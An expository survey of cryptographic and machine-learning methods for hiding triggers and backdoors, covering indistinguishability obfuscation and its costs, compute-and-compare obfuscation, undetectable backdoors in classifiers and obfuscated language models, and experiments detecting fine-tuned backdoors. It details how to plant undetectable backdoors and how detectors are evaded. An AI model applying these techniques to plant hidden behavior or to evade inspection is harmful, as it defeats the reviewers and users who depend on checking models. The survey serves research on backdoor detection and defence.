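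Jain and Jin's construction for Turing machines needs a circuit obfuscator that resists attackers running in more than polynomial time. In *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) need only one that resists polynomial-time attackers, plus standard assumptions. Their security proof changes the obfuscated program's behavior on all inputs at once, instead of one at a time. They can also start from a version of iO for which an efficient algorithm could confirm a break. Ordinary iO lacks this feature because anyone claiming a break must show that the two circuits were equivalent.

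The requirement of a proof excludes some pairs of equivalent programs. Suppose one program receives a string of n ones and outputs 1 if n is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and 0 otherwise, while another always outputs 0. If the conjecture is true, the programs are equivalent, but Jain and Jin's theorem doesn't guarantee that their obfuscations are indistinguishable unless PV can prove the equivalence. This restriction is probably small in practice, because someone who relies on two programs being equivalent usually knows why they are, and Jain and Jin show that PV can formalize much of the reasoning cryptographers need.

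### What it costs to run

Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015), in *Idea*, implemented the candidate of Garg and colleagues and found it "far away from being practical". In a 2017 test of another early scheme, obfuscating a program that outputs the AND of 32 bits took 23.5 minutes. The obfuscated program filled 11.6 gigabytes but ran in 77 milliseconds. An obfuscated version of AES, a standard encryption algorithm, would by one estimate fill 18 petabytes and take about 272 years to run once.

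The better-founded constructions did not make indistinguishability obfuscation practical. The security expert Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called the result of Jain, Lin and Sahai "not even remotely close to being practical".

Machina iO, a research team at the Ethereum Foundation, is making the main attempt to build a usable version. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If "4-bit" means four input bits and one output bit, the circuit's complete truth table is 16 bits long, and publishing that table would obfuscate the circuit perfectly.

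The team's construction, Diamond iO (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), replaces the repeated encryption with matrix products. The obfuscated program contains two matrices for each input bit, and the user picks one from each pair and multiplies the chosen matrices to get an encoding of their input. The scheme handles only functions whose outputs look random, so to obfuscate an arbitrary circuit it combines each output with a hash of the input, which the user can compute and remove.

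Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, listed what the first implementation lacked. The implementation encrypted only a single key, not the whole circuit, and left out the hash step. The team could not prove its pseudorandom function secure, and its parameters may have been too optimistic. A full and secure version would therefore probably need a larger file than the first implementation's 50 gigabytes.

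The revised Diamond iO paper of June 2026 estimates that the matrix products are at least 2^118 times faster than the step they replace. They account for less than 10^-31 percent of the estimated time to run the obfuscated program, so even if they took only one operation, the rest would take more than 10^33 operations. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need over 30 million years for that.

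Diamond iO also relies on private-coin evasive LWE, one of the assumptions with known counterexamples, and on a new assumption called all-product LWE. Suegami argues that changes to the construction prevent the recent attacks. The security proof requires some parameters to grow in proportion to 2^L for L input bits. In *MachinaIO*, the team's project proposal, Sora and Enrico plan to ignore this requirement until they build a production-level application. They argue that smaller parameters do not necessarily allow a practical attack.

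The team plans to obfuscate only a small part of each application. Fully homomorphic encryption would handle the main computation, and a small obfuscated program would check a proof that the computation was correct before decrypting the result. But such a proof takes up more than 80,000 input bits (10 kilobytes), and according to the proposal, the implementation supports only a few.

PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that includes the team, published a roadmap in *Machina iO* that set a target of at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026 and put the year's work at 10% complete. An undated PSE draft of the page gives 20% and allows a concrete estimate of the hardware and time required in place of a working program. A truth table for 64 input bits has about 1.8 × 10^19 rows, so obfuscation at that size would finally do something that a table can't. It would still not protect a 64-bit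 trigger from testing, because a million machines each trying a billion inputs a second would find it within about five hours.

### How firm the premise is

The claim that iO exists is fairly solid by the standards of cryptography when reviewers have ordinary computers. It follows from three assumptions that researchers studied before anyone used them for obfuscation. The constructions need these assumptions in a strong form, in which any attack must take more than 2^(n^ε) steps for some constant ε above zero.

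The 3-SAT algorithms of autumn 2026 are relevant to this condition. Each output bit of a local generator constrains a few bits of the seed, so recovering the seed is much like solving 3-SAT. But refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not by itself refute the assumption, because ε can be very small. Against quantum computers, the claim rests on much newer assumptions, and the record of earlier ones gives little reason for confidence.

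Theorems about what a reviewer can achieve in polynomial time hold if iO exists, however large its practical overhead. But that overhead makes iO impractical for ordinary software. An obfuscated payment program with only a few lines of logic would fill many gigabytes, and its author would have to explain the size to reviewers.

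## How cryptography hides a trigger from someone reading the code

A program's author can hide a trigger with a one-way function, but a reviewer can still see the check and the payload. Compute-and-compare obfuscation hides the payload too. To hide the fact that the program has a special case at all, the author needs indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

### Hiding the trigger

The simplest method is to store f(k), where f is a one-way function, instead of the trigger k itself. A reviewer who reads the check learns that some secret value gets a payment approved regardless of the balance. That is usually reason enough to reject the program, even though the reviewer can't work out the value.

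A one-way function can still reveal part of its input. For example, a function that copies the first half of k into its output and scrambles only the second half can be one-way, because recovering all of k is still infeasible. Under the stricter VBB definition, the stored value must reveal nothing about k that a reviewer couldn't learn by testing guesses. Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, achieved a slightly relaxed form of this for point functions by assuming a "very strong" one-way permutation. A permutation gives each n-bit input a different n-bit output, and "very strong" means roughly that efficient attackers can invert it barely more often than by guessing.

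Unix systems check passwords in much the same way, by storing a scrambled version of each password. Wee points out that an obfuscated point function is what such a system needs, because someone who steals the stored value can do little better than a dictionary attack, trying likely passwords one by one. Lynn and colleagues had shown in 2004 that point functions can be obfuscated if the hash function behaves like a truly random function, an assumption Wee's proof does not require.

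The reviewer can also try a dictionary attack. If the trigger is a string of eight lowercase letters, there are 26^8, or about 2 × 10^11, possibilities, and a machine that tests a billion a second can test them all in three and a half minutes. The attack is infeasible if k is a random 128-bit value.

### Hiding the payload as well

A point function can also return a message instead of a single bit. *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* describes how an obfuscator for such functions gives a "digital locker", a form of encryption in which learning anything about the message is as hard as finding the key by exhaustive search. This holds even if the key is a weak password, though the search is then short. If the payload is in a locker, the reviewer can see that the program tries each reference field as a key and acts on any message it decrypts, but cannot see what that message would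 be.

A locker opens only for one fixed key. In 2017, two groups independently found a much more general version. Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, start from any efficiently computable function f, a target value y and a message z:

```
CC[f, y, z](x):  if f(x) = y, output z; otherwise output nothing
```

Goyal, Koppula and Waters call y the lock value in *Lockable Obfuscation*. The function f could depend on the whole payment request, including the merchant, the date and the last digits of the amount, so the reviewer would not even learn which parts of the request matter.

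Suppose the author picks y at random, independently of f and z. Goyal and colleagues prove that a simulator given only the sizes of f and z can then produce a program that no efficient reviewer can tell from the real one. The code therefore reveals nothing to such a reviewer except those sizes. Wichs and Zirdelis allow y to come from other distributions, provided it remains hard enough to predict for someone who knows f and z. The guarantee would fail without some such condition. If f had only one output bit, for example, the reviewer could quickly find inputs that produce each value, and one of them would release the message.

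The simulator does not need to query the program. *Lecture 9*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, explains that a tester who does not know y would almost always see the program reject, so the simulator can answer every query with a rejection. Wichs and Zirdelis explain that such a program is still useful because some users have extra information about y. The program works for them and stays opaque to everyone else. With a planted payload, the author has that information and the reviewer does not.

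### How compute-and-compare obfuscation works

The construction represents f as a set of branching programs, one for each output bit. Each is a flowchart whose states are arranged in levels. At each level the program reads one input bit, which determines the next state. The last level has one state for output 0 and another for output 1.

1. The obfuscator assigns a random-looking matrix to every state. For each level, it also picks two secret matrices, one for each value of the input bit.
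2. For each level and bit value, it publishes a matrix C with small entries. Multiplying the matrix A of the current state by C gives S × A′ plus a little noise, where A′ belongs to the next state and S is the secret matrix for that level and bit.
3. The user starts with the matrix of the first state and multiplies by one published matrix per level, following the bits of the input. At the end they hold S* × A_end plus noise, where S* is the product of the secrets along the way and A_end depends on whether the output bit is 0 or 1.
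4. The branching programs for all the output bits share the same secrets, so S* is the same for each. The obfuscator chose the final matrices so that the ones matching the bits of y add up to zero. The user adds up the results. If f(x) = y, only noise is left, and the entries are small. Otherwise they are large and look random.

The noise hides the secret matrices if the learning with errors (LWE) assumption holds. If y is unpredictable enough, the final matrices look as if the obfuscator had chosen them independently, so the zero sum does not reveal y. Fully homomorphic encryption extends the method from short branching programs to arbitrary circuits.

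The published matrices come from a multilinear map, the same kind of tool that attackers broke in early iO candidates. Wichs and Zirdelis use it only in a restricted way that they can prove secure. Many iO proofs handle the possible inputs one at a time. Goyal and colleagues note that theirs does not, so LWE only has to resist attackers who run in polynomial time.

Wichs and Zirdelis cite an earlier result that no method can give this kind of guarantee, with auxiliary input, for every program that almost always outputs 0. The class of programs they obfuscate covers a large part of what is possible.

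### What the reviewer can still see

A payment program that uses a locked block has to contain the block and some code that acts on its output. The reviewer can see both but can't tell whether the block contains anything. *On Perfect Correctness in (Lockable) Obfuscation* (Goyal, Koppula and colleagues, 2020) describes the security guarantee, which is that if the lock value is random, nobody can efficiently tell a real obfuscation from a "dummy" one.

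This protects the author only if honest payment programs also contain dummy blocks, and there is no obvious reason why they should. A reviewer who gets no good explanation for the block can delete it, and the program will still handle every ordinary request correctly because the block does nothing on those requests.

### Hiding that there is a special case

Let C be the clean payment program and let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256. The author adds one check, which contains a 256-bit constant r:

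```
C_r(request with reference field x):
    if G(x) = r, run the payload
    otherwise, run C
```

If the author publishes C_r as it stands, the reviewer can see the check but can't tell whether any reference field passes it. If r was chosen at random, the payload is almost certainly dead code, meaning it never runs. If the author instead picked a random s and set r = G(s), the reference field s triggers the payload.

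Obfuscation removes the check from view. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, prove this for circuits as a step towards their result on neural networks. The proof compares three programs that the reviewer might receive:

| Program | What the author obfuscates |
|---|---|
| Honest | C, padded with useless gates to the size of C_r |
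| Dead | C_r, with r a random 256-bit string |
| Live | C_r, with r = G(s) for a random 128-bit string s |

**The honest and dead programs look alike.** The chance that a random r is an output of G is at most 2^128 / 2^256 = 2^-128. Whenever r is not an output, no reference field passes the check, so C_r computes the same function as C. The padded C and C_r also have the same size, so by the definition of iO, an efficient reviewer's probability of answering "yes" differs between their obfuscations by at most a small amount, ε_iO. Allowing for the chance that r is an output, the gap between the honest and dead programs is at most 2^-128 + ε_iO.

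**The dead and live programs look alike.** If an efficient reviewer could tell them apart, we could use that reviewer to attack G. Given a 256-bit string t, we write the program C_t, obfuscate it and give it to the reviewer. This is the dead program if t is random and the live one if t is the output of G on a random seed. The reviewer's answer would therefore separate random strings from outputs of G, which no efficient algorithm can do. The reviewer's advantage in telling the programs apart is at most ε_G, the best advantage that any attacker of similar speed can achieve against G. This step requires the obfuscator to run in polynomial time, because otherwise our attack on G would be too slow to count as efficient.

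Adding the two gaps, any efficient reviewer's probability of answering "yes" differs between the honest and live programs by at most

```
2^-128 + ε_iO + ε_G
```

The live program still contains a working trigger. Its author knows s, and a request with s in the reference field passes the check because G(s) = r.

The value 2^-128 is exact, while ε_iO and ε_G depend on assumptions. The theory only requires these two to be negligible as the lengths involved grow, so their size for a given program depends on the generator and obfuscator used.

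The trigger and the payload are hidden as well, because the live program looks just like the honest one. If a reviewer could find an input on which the live program differs from C, they could use it to tell the live program from the honest one, which has no such input. If they could learn anything about the payload, they could also tell the two apart, because the honest program has no payload.

Suppose one author in ten plants a trigger this way and the other nine submit honest obfuscations. Before reading a submission, the reviewer should put the chance of a trigger at one in ten, and no efficient analysis of the submission will change that estimate much.

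### Why the clean source does not help

The proof holds even if the reviewer has the readable source of C and can look for a difference between it and the submission. The iO guarantee covers any two equivalent circuits, including ones the reviewer has in full, and our attack on G already used C to write C_t.

The reviewer could combine C and the submission into a miter, a circuit that outputs 1 on any input where the two disagree. The miter is satisfiable if the submission is live and unsatisfiable if it is honest. If iO and pseudorandom generators exist, this construction can produce, on demand, satisfiability problems that no efficient solver can decide.

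A reviewer cannot check a submission by running the obfuscator on C and comparing the files, because the obfuscator makes random choices and two honest runs give different files. If the author has to reveal those choices, the reviewer can repeat the run exactly, and if the files match, the submission computes the same function as C. An author who planted a live trigger could not invent choices that pass this test, because the obfuscator never turns C into a program for a different function.

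### Why the proof uses a generator

Putting the payload behind a hard satisfiability problem would be simpler, but Kalavasis and colleagues explain why this does not work as it stands. The honest program would contain a formula with no solution, and the dishonest one a formula with a solution that only the author knows. But for any particular formula with a solution, there is a trivial algorithm that has the solution written into it and checks it. The hardness of satisfiability means only that no single efficient algorithm solves every formula. To keep a trigger undetectable, the author needs a random way of producing formulas that defeats every efficient algorithm, and P ≠ NP is not known to provide one.

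The program's author uses a generator to draw a fresh value s each time, so a reviewer could have the right answer written down in advance only by luck.

The generator also has to stretch its input. If G were a one-way permutation, every r would be the output of some reference field, so the check could never be dead code. C_r would always differ from C on one input, and the iO guarantee would not apply directly. Barak and colleagues also defined a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, that covers this case. Under it, anyone who can tell two obfuscated programs apart can also find an input on which the programs differ, so detecting the special case would be about as hard as finding k. The proof doesn't need this stronger kind of obfuscator because it uses an intermediate program in which the check is dead code.

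### When the reviewer sees the trigger

Whoever wrote the live program risks exposure each time they use the trigger. If the malicious request ends up in a log, a reviewer can run the submission on that request and watch it approve an overdraft. Anyone else who sees the request can copy s and use it.

Kalavasis and colleagues address the copying with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Their program runs the payload only if the input contains both s and a valid signature on the rest of the input. Someone without the secret key can't make a new input that does this, even after seeing many of them. They write that this protection depends on obfuscation, since a reader could otherwise find the secret key in the program. That appears to be a mistake, because the program they define needs only the public key.

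Signatures don't stop a reviewer who has seen the trigger from recognizing the harm. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove that for some functions, even a reviewer who has the trigger can fail to detect the change. The reviewer receives either an honest program and a random input, or an altered program and the one input on which the programmer changed its output. Assuming iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient reviewer can tell the two cases apart noticeably better than by random guessing for some circuits.

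Their honest program is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a secret key K and one output bit. The proof uses a special kind of pseudorandom function whose owner can "puncture" the key at an input x*. The punctured key gives the right output everywhere else, but to someone who holds it, the output at x* still looks like a coin toss. The argument then takes two steps:

1. Replace K with the punctured key and store the correct bit for x* in the program. The function is the same as before, so iO hides the replacement.
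2. Flip the stored bit. With only the punctured key, nobody can efficiently tell the correct bit from the wrong one, so this change goes unnoticed too.

The reviewer has the altered program and the input on which it is wrong, but cannot tell that anything is wrong. Unlike the planting proof, this argument would fail if the reviewer had the clean source, because they could run it on x* and compare the outputs. The argument also needs a function whose correct outputs look random. A reviewer of the payment program who received s could detect the error just by comparing the amount with the balance.

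### What the proof assumes

The planting proof needs a pseudorandom generator as well as iO, because iO alone does not guarantee that any problem is hard.

The proof also has a requirement that Kalavasis and colleagues leave implicit, which is that the honest program in the comparison must be padded to the size of the one with the extra check. If honest authors never pad their programs, a reviewer who knows how big an obfuscated C should be could notice that the submission is too large. A strict size limit would not reliably catch a malicious author, though, because they might find a more compact circuit for C and use the saved gates for the check and the payload. The submission would then be the same size as an honest obfuscation of the original C, and the proof would still apply.

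The most important assumption is that the reviewer accepts obfuscated programs. The theorem compares the live program with an honest program that has also been obfuscated, not with readable code. Anyone can tell obfuscated code from ordinary source, so a reviewer who rejects whatever they cannot read will reject both programs.

Kalavasis and colleagues explicitly assume that developers routinely obfuscate their models before releasing them, to protect trade secrets and private training data. They point out that Microsoft distributes Office as binary code without its source. This assumption may be reasonable for a company selling a finished product, but it is harder to defend for a patch to an open-source project, or for code that an AI system writes for a developer who expects to maintain it.

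### Assumptions and costs compared

The methods differ greatly in what they require:

| What the author hides | Tool | What security rests on | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | One-way permutation or hash function | Wee's strong assumption in the proof, confidence in the hash function in practice | Negligible |
| The trigger and payload | Digital locker | Assumptions similar to those for point functions | Low for practical versions, such as password-based encryption |
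| The trigger, payload and condition f | Compute-and-compare obfuscation | LWE, a standard assumption | High |
| That there is a special case | iO and a pseudorandom generator | The assumptions behind iO, in a strong form | Far out of reach for ordinary software |

Hiding a trigger with a hash function is the most efficient method, and hash functions are widely trusted, but Wee's proof relies on a stronger assumption than ordinary one-wayness. Compute-and-compare obfuscation has a better-established foundation but is much less efficient. The standard conversion can turn a circuit ten gates deep into a branching program with about a million levels (4^10), and the obfuscator publishes two large matrices for each level and output bit.

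The foundations also matter if the reviewer has a large quantum computer. Such a computer would undermine the proof that the special case is invisible, but it would probably not expose what a compute-and-compare program hides. *Lockable Obfuscation from Circularly Insecure Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) lists iO and LWE as the only earlier foundations for lockable obfuscation, so a programmer worried about quantum computers would have had to use LWE or one of the newer, less tested versions of iO.

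## Trained models as programs nobody can read

A reviewer can reject an obfuscated payment program because honest programmers normally submit code that people can read. This test doesn't work for neural networks, because even those trained honestly are unreadable. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are set by a training algorithm rather than a programmer. The algorithm usually starts from random values and adjusts them until the network gives good answers on a set of examples.

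A reviewer who has all of a network's weights can run it, but usually can't tell what any particular weight is for. No line of code would show a comparison with a secret value. The reviewer often has no specification either, because people tend to train a network when they can't write down the rule they want.

### Defining an undetectable backdoor

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications it withheld from training. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, and it sells this service to applicants.

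In their definition, a backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change an input slightly so that the classifier puts it in the opposite class. Practically every loan application has a backdoored version close to it, whereas the payment program had a single trigger value.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient reviewer can tell the company's classifier from one that a particular honest training algorithm would have produced. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three constructions:

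| Classifiers covered | What the reviewer has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Query access | One-way functions exist |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | All weights and the training data | At least one of two lattice problems is hard for quantum computers |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | All weights and the training data | Small cliques hidden in random graphs are hard to find |

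(A hidden layer is a layer between the input and the output.)

### A signature hidden in the input

The construction for arbitrary classifiers uses digital signatures, which nobody can forge without the secret key. It splits the input of a classifier h into a main part w, one bit y and an n-bit string σ:

```
h'(w, y, σ):  if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), output the class that y selects
              otherwise, output h(w, y, σ)
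```

To get an application approved, the company sets y to "approve", signs w and y, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits, which could be the last digits of various amounts. The company doesn't need the training data, and someone who sees many backdoored applications still can't produce a new one.

A reviewer with query access could notice a difference between h and h' only by submitting a valid signature, which would require forging one. Even a reviewer who has all the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the two differ. But that reviewer may be able to see that the network contains a signature checker, which would be reason enough to reject it.

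Goldwasser and colleagues show that a checker for one lattice-based signature scheme fits into four layers of threshold and sine units, so it adds no depth to a network that already has four layers. They think it would look more natural than a general-purpose checker, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar limitation in an earlier backdoor for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Its designers compiled cryptographic functions into the weights. No efficient reviewer can make the model show the hidden behavior, but someone who reads the weights may be able to detect the backdoor.

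### Tampering only with the random numbers

The cosine construction withstands full access. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. For an input x made up of d numbers, each hidden unit computes

```
φ_i(x) = cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))
```

The training algorithm draws the d numbers in g_i from a normal distribution and b_i uniformly between 0 and 1, and never changes them. It then uses the training data to choose one output weight w_i for each unit. The sign of the sum w_1φ_1(x) + w_2φ_2(x) + … determines the class.

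A dishonest trainer does almost the same:

1. Pick a secret list of d numbers, s, most of which are zero.
2. Draw each g_i from an altered distribution in which g_i · s is always very close to a whole number plus one half.
3. Choose the output weights honestly, using the client's data.
4. To flip the classification of an input x, submit x + s instead.

Adding s changes g_i · x by a value such as 3.5, so the angle inside the cosine changes by an odd number of half turns. If g_i · x + b_i was 0.1, the unit's output goes from cos 36° = 0.81 to cos 1296° = −0.81. Every unit changes sign in this way, so the weighted sum does too, whatever output weights the training produced. (The sum must not be too close to zero to begin with, because g_i · s is only approximately a half-integer.)

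Cryptographers call the altered distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the g_i lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to s. If s has 100 non-zero entries, the layers are only a twentieth of a standard deviation apart. Anyone who knows s can detect the layers by computing g_i · s, but without s, distinguishing the pancakes from a normal distribution is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers is based on these problems.

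The proof that the backdoor is undetectable starts by supposing that an efficient reviewer could tell the two kinds of network apart. Given some g_i from an unknown source, we could then run the ordinary training algorithm on them, show the resulting network to the reviewer, and learn from the answer whether the g_i came from the pancake distribution. The same argument applies if the reviewer also sees the training data, because we have that data and can supply it.

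The bank could therefore inspect the data, confirm that the company ran exactly the agreed algorithm, and still receive a backdoored classifier if the company supplied the random numbers. One drawback for the company is that anyone who sees both an application and its backdoored version can subtract one from the other to get s, and then use s on any application. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes an implementation of the construction.

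The version for ReLU units also alters only the random weights. The classifier averages the outputs of all the hidden units and answers "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold. The dishonest trainer draws the weights with slightly more variance in one secret direction, so moving an input in that direction raises the average. To detect the extra variance, a reviewer would have to solve a problem at least as hard as planted clique. The task in planted clique is to tell whether someone has taken a random graph with n nodes and connected a group of far fewer than √n of them all to one another.

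This backdoor seems to add less than the cosine one. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that ordinary inputs have length 1, for which the average output is about 0.4. If the extra variance is as large as the normal variance and the trainer moves an input by a distance of 2 in the secret direction, the average roughly triples. But longer inputs produce larger outputs, so the same move would more than double the average in an honest network, which is probably enough to cross any useful threshold. Goldwasser and colleagues give only a proof sketch for this version and say they made no effort to optimize it.

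The cosine result also limits a reviewer's ability to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that no small change to an input can flip its classification. Suppose an honest training algorithm always produced robust classifiers, and someone found an undetectable backdoor for it. An efficient test that never approved a backdoored classifier would have to reject nearly all the honest ones too, because no efficient test can distinguish the two kinds. The cosine backdoor works even if the trainer chooses the output weights with a method designed to guarantee robustness.

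### How far these results reach

Most networks in use have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. The two results for reviewers with full access cover networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues call these results a proof of concept. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the known distribution of these weights gives a natural standard for what a clean network looks like. Nobody has a comparable formula for the weights of an ordinary trained network, which makes it harder to prove that a backdoor is undetectable but also leaves a reviewer without a clear standard to check against.

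The more recent *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors for deeper networks that, if the result holds, no algorithm can detect even with unlimited computing power. Like the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, these backdoors let someone flip a classification by slightly altering the input, which is a different kind of behavior from a hidden instruction in a language model.

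### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis and colleagues cover far more networks by adding an obfuscation step. They apply their method for planting a trigger with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as follows:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Convert it into a circuit that reads the first k binary digits of each input number.
3. Add the hidden check, which reads its trigger from the least significant of those digits.
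4. Obfuscate the circuit with iO.
5. Convert the result back into a network.

An honest developer does everything except step 3. If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient reviewer can tell an honest result from a backdoored one, even with all the weights. The theorem covers any trained network whose output changes by at most some fixed multiple L of the change in its input. Converting the network to a circuit causes an error of at most L/2^k, where k is the number of binary digits used, so each extra digit halves the bound.

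Text has no least significant digits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues hide the trigger in the prompt by steganography, which conceals one message inside another. In their example, certain words can be spelled correctly or with a common typo, and each choice encodes one bit, so a 128-bit trigger would need 128 such words. When the network detects the trigger, a second, malicious language model takes over. They assume that a suitable way of hiding the trigger exists and do not construct one. Their language-model version also leaves out the signature that stops others from copying a trigger.

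*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* notes that this approach requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. Such a network is probably easy to tell from one that came straight out of training, because many of its units would act as logic gates. The fact that ordinary networks are unreadable therefore doesn't protect this kind of backdoor. A reviewer with no reason to expect an obfuscated network can reject it, just as they could reject an obfuscated payment program.

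Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company that now only lets customers query its model could give them an obfuscated copy to run on their own computers without revealing how it works. But iO is already impractical for tiny circuits, and a large language model has billions of weights. Honest developers would also have to pad their circuits, to about twice the size if the malicious model is as large as the honest one. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical" and leave open whether tools weaker than iO would be enough.

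### The difficulty of verifying a network

Verifying a network can be hard even if nobody has used cryptography to hide anything. Großmann cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One can see why from the fact that ReLU units can imitate logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then:

```
NOT a:    1 − a
a AND b:  ReLU(a + b − 1)
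a OR b:   1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)
```

Network inputs can also be fractions, but for x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring this value to be zero for each input therefore rules out fractions. A method that could always decide whether some input produces a given output would then solve satisfiability. The problem is in NP because a "yes" answer has a short proof, which is a list of the active ReLU units. Given that list, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly find a suitable input.

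The problem is much harder for transformers that accept inputs of any length. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified type called the unique-hard-attention transformer. Each position in the text copies information from the single position with the highest score, instead of mixing information from other positions as in an ordinary transformer. A fixed rule breaks ties. The transformer then accepts or rejects the whole text.

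They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory exponential in the size of the input. The hardest problems in this class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP. Under standard assumptions, these two problems need doubly exponential time.

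A transformer whose size is polynomial in N can count to 2^(2^N), which for N = 10 is already more than 10^308. The shortest text it accepts can also be doubly exponentially long in N, so a model may have a trigger too long for anyone to write down.

Deployed language models have a maximum input length, which rules out very long triggers. If a reviewer considers only inputs up to a practical limit, any trigger is again a short proof that anyone can check by running the model, so the search for one is in NP. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that no efficient method works for all texts and all transformers of the kind they study, but we can conclude less from their result about a particular model with a fixed limit.

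As with circuits, these are worst-case results. But chip verification is manageable because of sweeping, which merges matching gates, and sweeping is likely to help less with neural networks. Retraining a network usually changes many weights slightly, so the old and new versions may have few internal values that match exactly.

### Finding planted triggers in language models

Experiments on language models have been more encouraging for reviewers. In most of them, researchers plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a model, or training it further on new examples. They then test whether a detector can find traces of the trigger in the model's weights or in its activations, the values its units produce as it processes text.

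*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for backdoor triggers in a model's weights without running the model. The method scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary and reports the highest-scoring one. It needs no training data, no collection of known backdoored models and no prior reason to suspect a backdoor. Khilar fixed the method before creating the test triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, planted in the small models SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. This result is strong, but the sample is small enough that it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 80%.

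The method did worse when the backdoors were designed to evade it. Khilar reported two ways of breaking it and tested eight models whose training penalized the signal it looks for. In each of the eight models, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, so the top-ranked token overall was no longer part of the trigger. A reviewer who did not know the trigger would not know which place to trust.

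*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a detector that trains one model to match another's activations and looks for differences that remain. The detector scores groups of prompts on different topics. In one example, it compared 518 groups, and the trigger was a prompt expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. In all eight backdoored models, the trigger's group ranked well above a random baseline and scored higher than closely related topics. The signal appeared during training even before the backdoor fully worked. Other people had made four of the eight models, presumably without this detector in mind. The approach seems better suited to triggers that belong to a topic than to random strings, which a reviewer would be unlikely to include among the groups.

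Other detectors wait for the trigger to arrive and try to flag it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures them by the probability that a triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Backdoor | Detectors based on activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A simple trigger, after enough training | Above 0.94 | Above 0.94 |
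| A trigger that depends on context | Near 0.5 for two standard methods | Nearly perfect |
| Trained to make clean and triggered activations look alike | Defeated by this kind of training in earlier work | Perfect |

The attribution method does not rely on patterns in the activations, so hiding those patterns unsurprisingly failed to defeat it. The experiment shows that one kind of detector can catch a backdoor built to evade another, but not how well the attribution method would work against a backdoor trained specifically to evade it.

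False alarms matter too, because most inputs contain no trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector called UNMASK on models that generate text by filling in blanks. The researchers used 50 clean prompts to set a threshold that should flag 5% of clean inputs, then tested it on 50 others. On models without a backdoor, it flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of them, depending on the setting. At those rates, a service handling a million clean prompts a day would get 52,000 to 76,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers.

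All of these detectors look for something that sets triggered inputs apart. If a hidden objective influences all of a model's answers, there may be no untriggered behavior to compare them with. The detectors' success with triggers is therefore not good evidence that they would find such an objective.

### Why the experiments do not contradict the theorems

The theorems show that, under certain assumptions and for certain kinds of network, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient reviewer will detect. They don't imply that every backdoor is hard to detect. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for responding to the trigger but not for hiding the changes that make it respond, and Khilar's detector finds those changes. A plain comparison with k in the payment program is similarly easy to find because nobody has hidden it, but that doesn't make a hash function easier to invert.

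A detector would have to pick out networks with pancake weights noticeably better than guessing, and keep doing so as the networks grew, to contradict the theorem about cosine networks. Such a detector would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that researchers believe are hard. None of the experiments on language models tests anything like this, because the researchers planted their backdoors through training, not cryptography.

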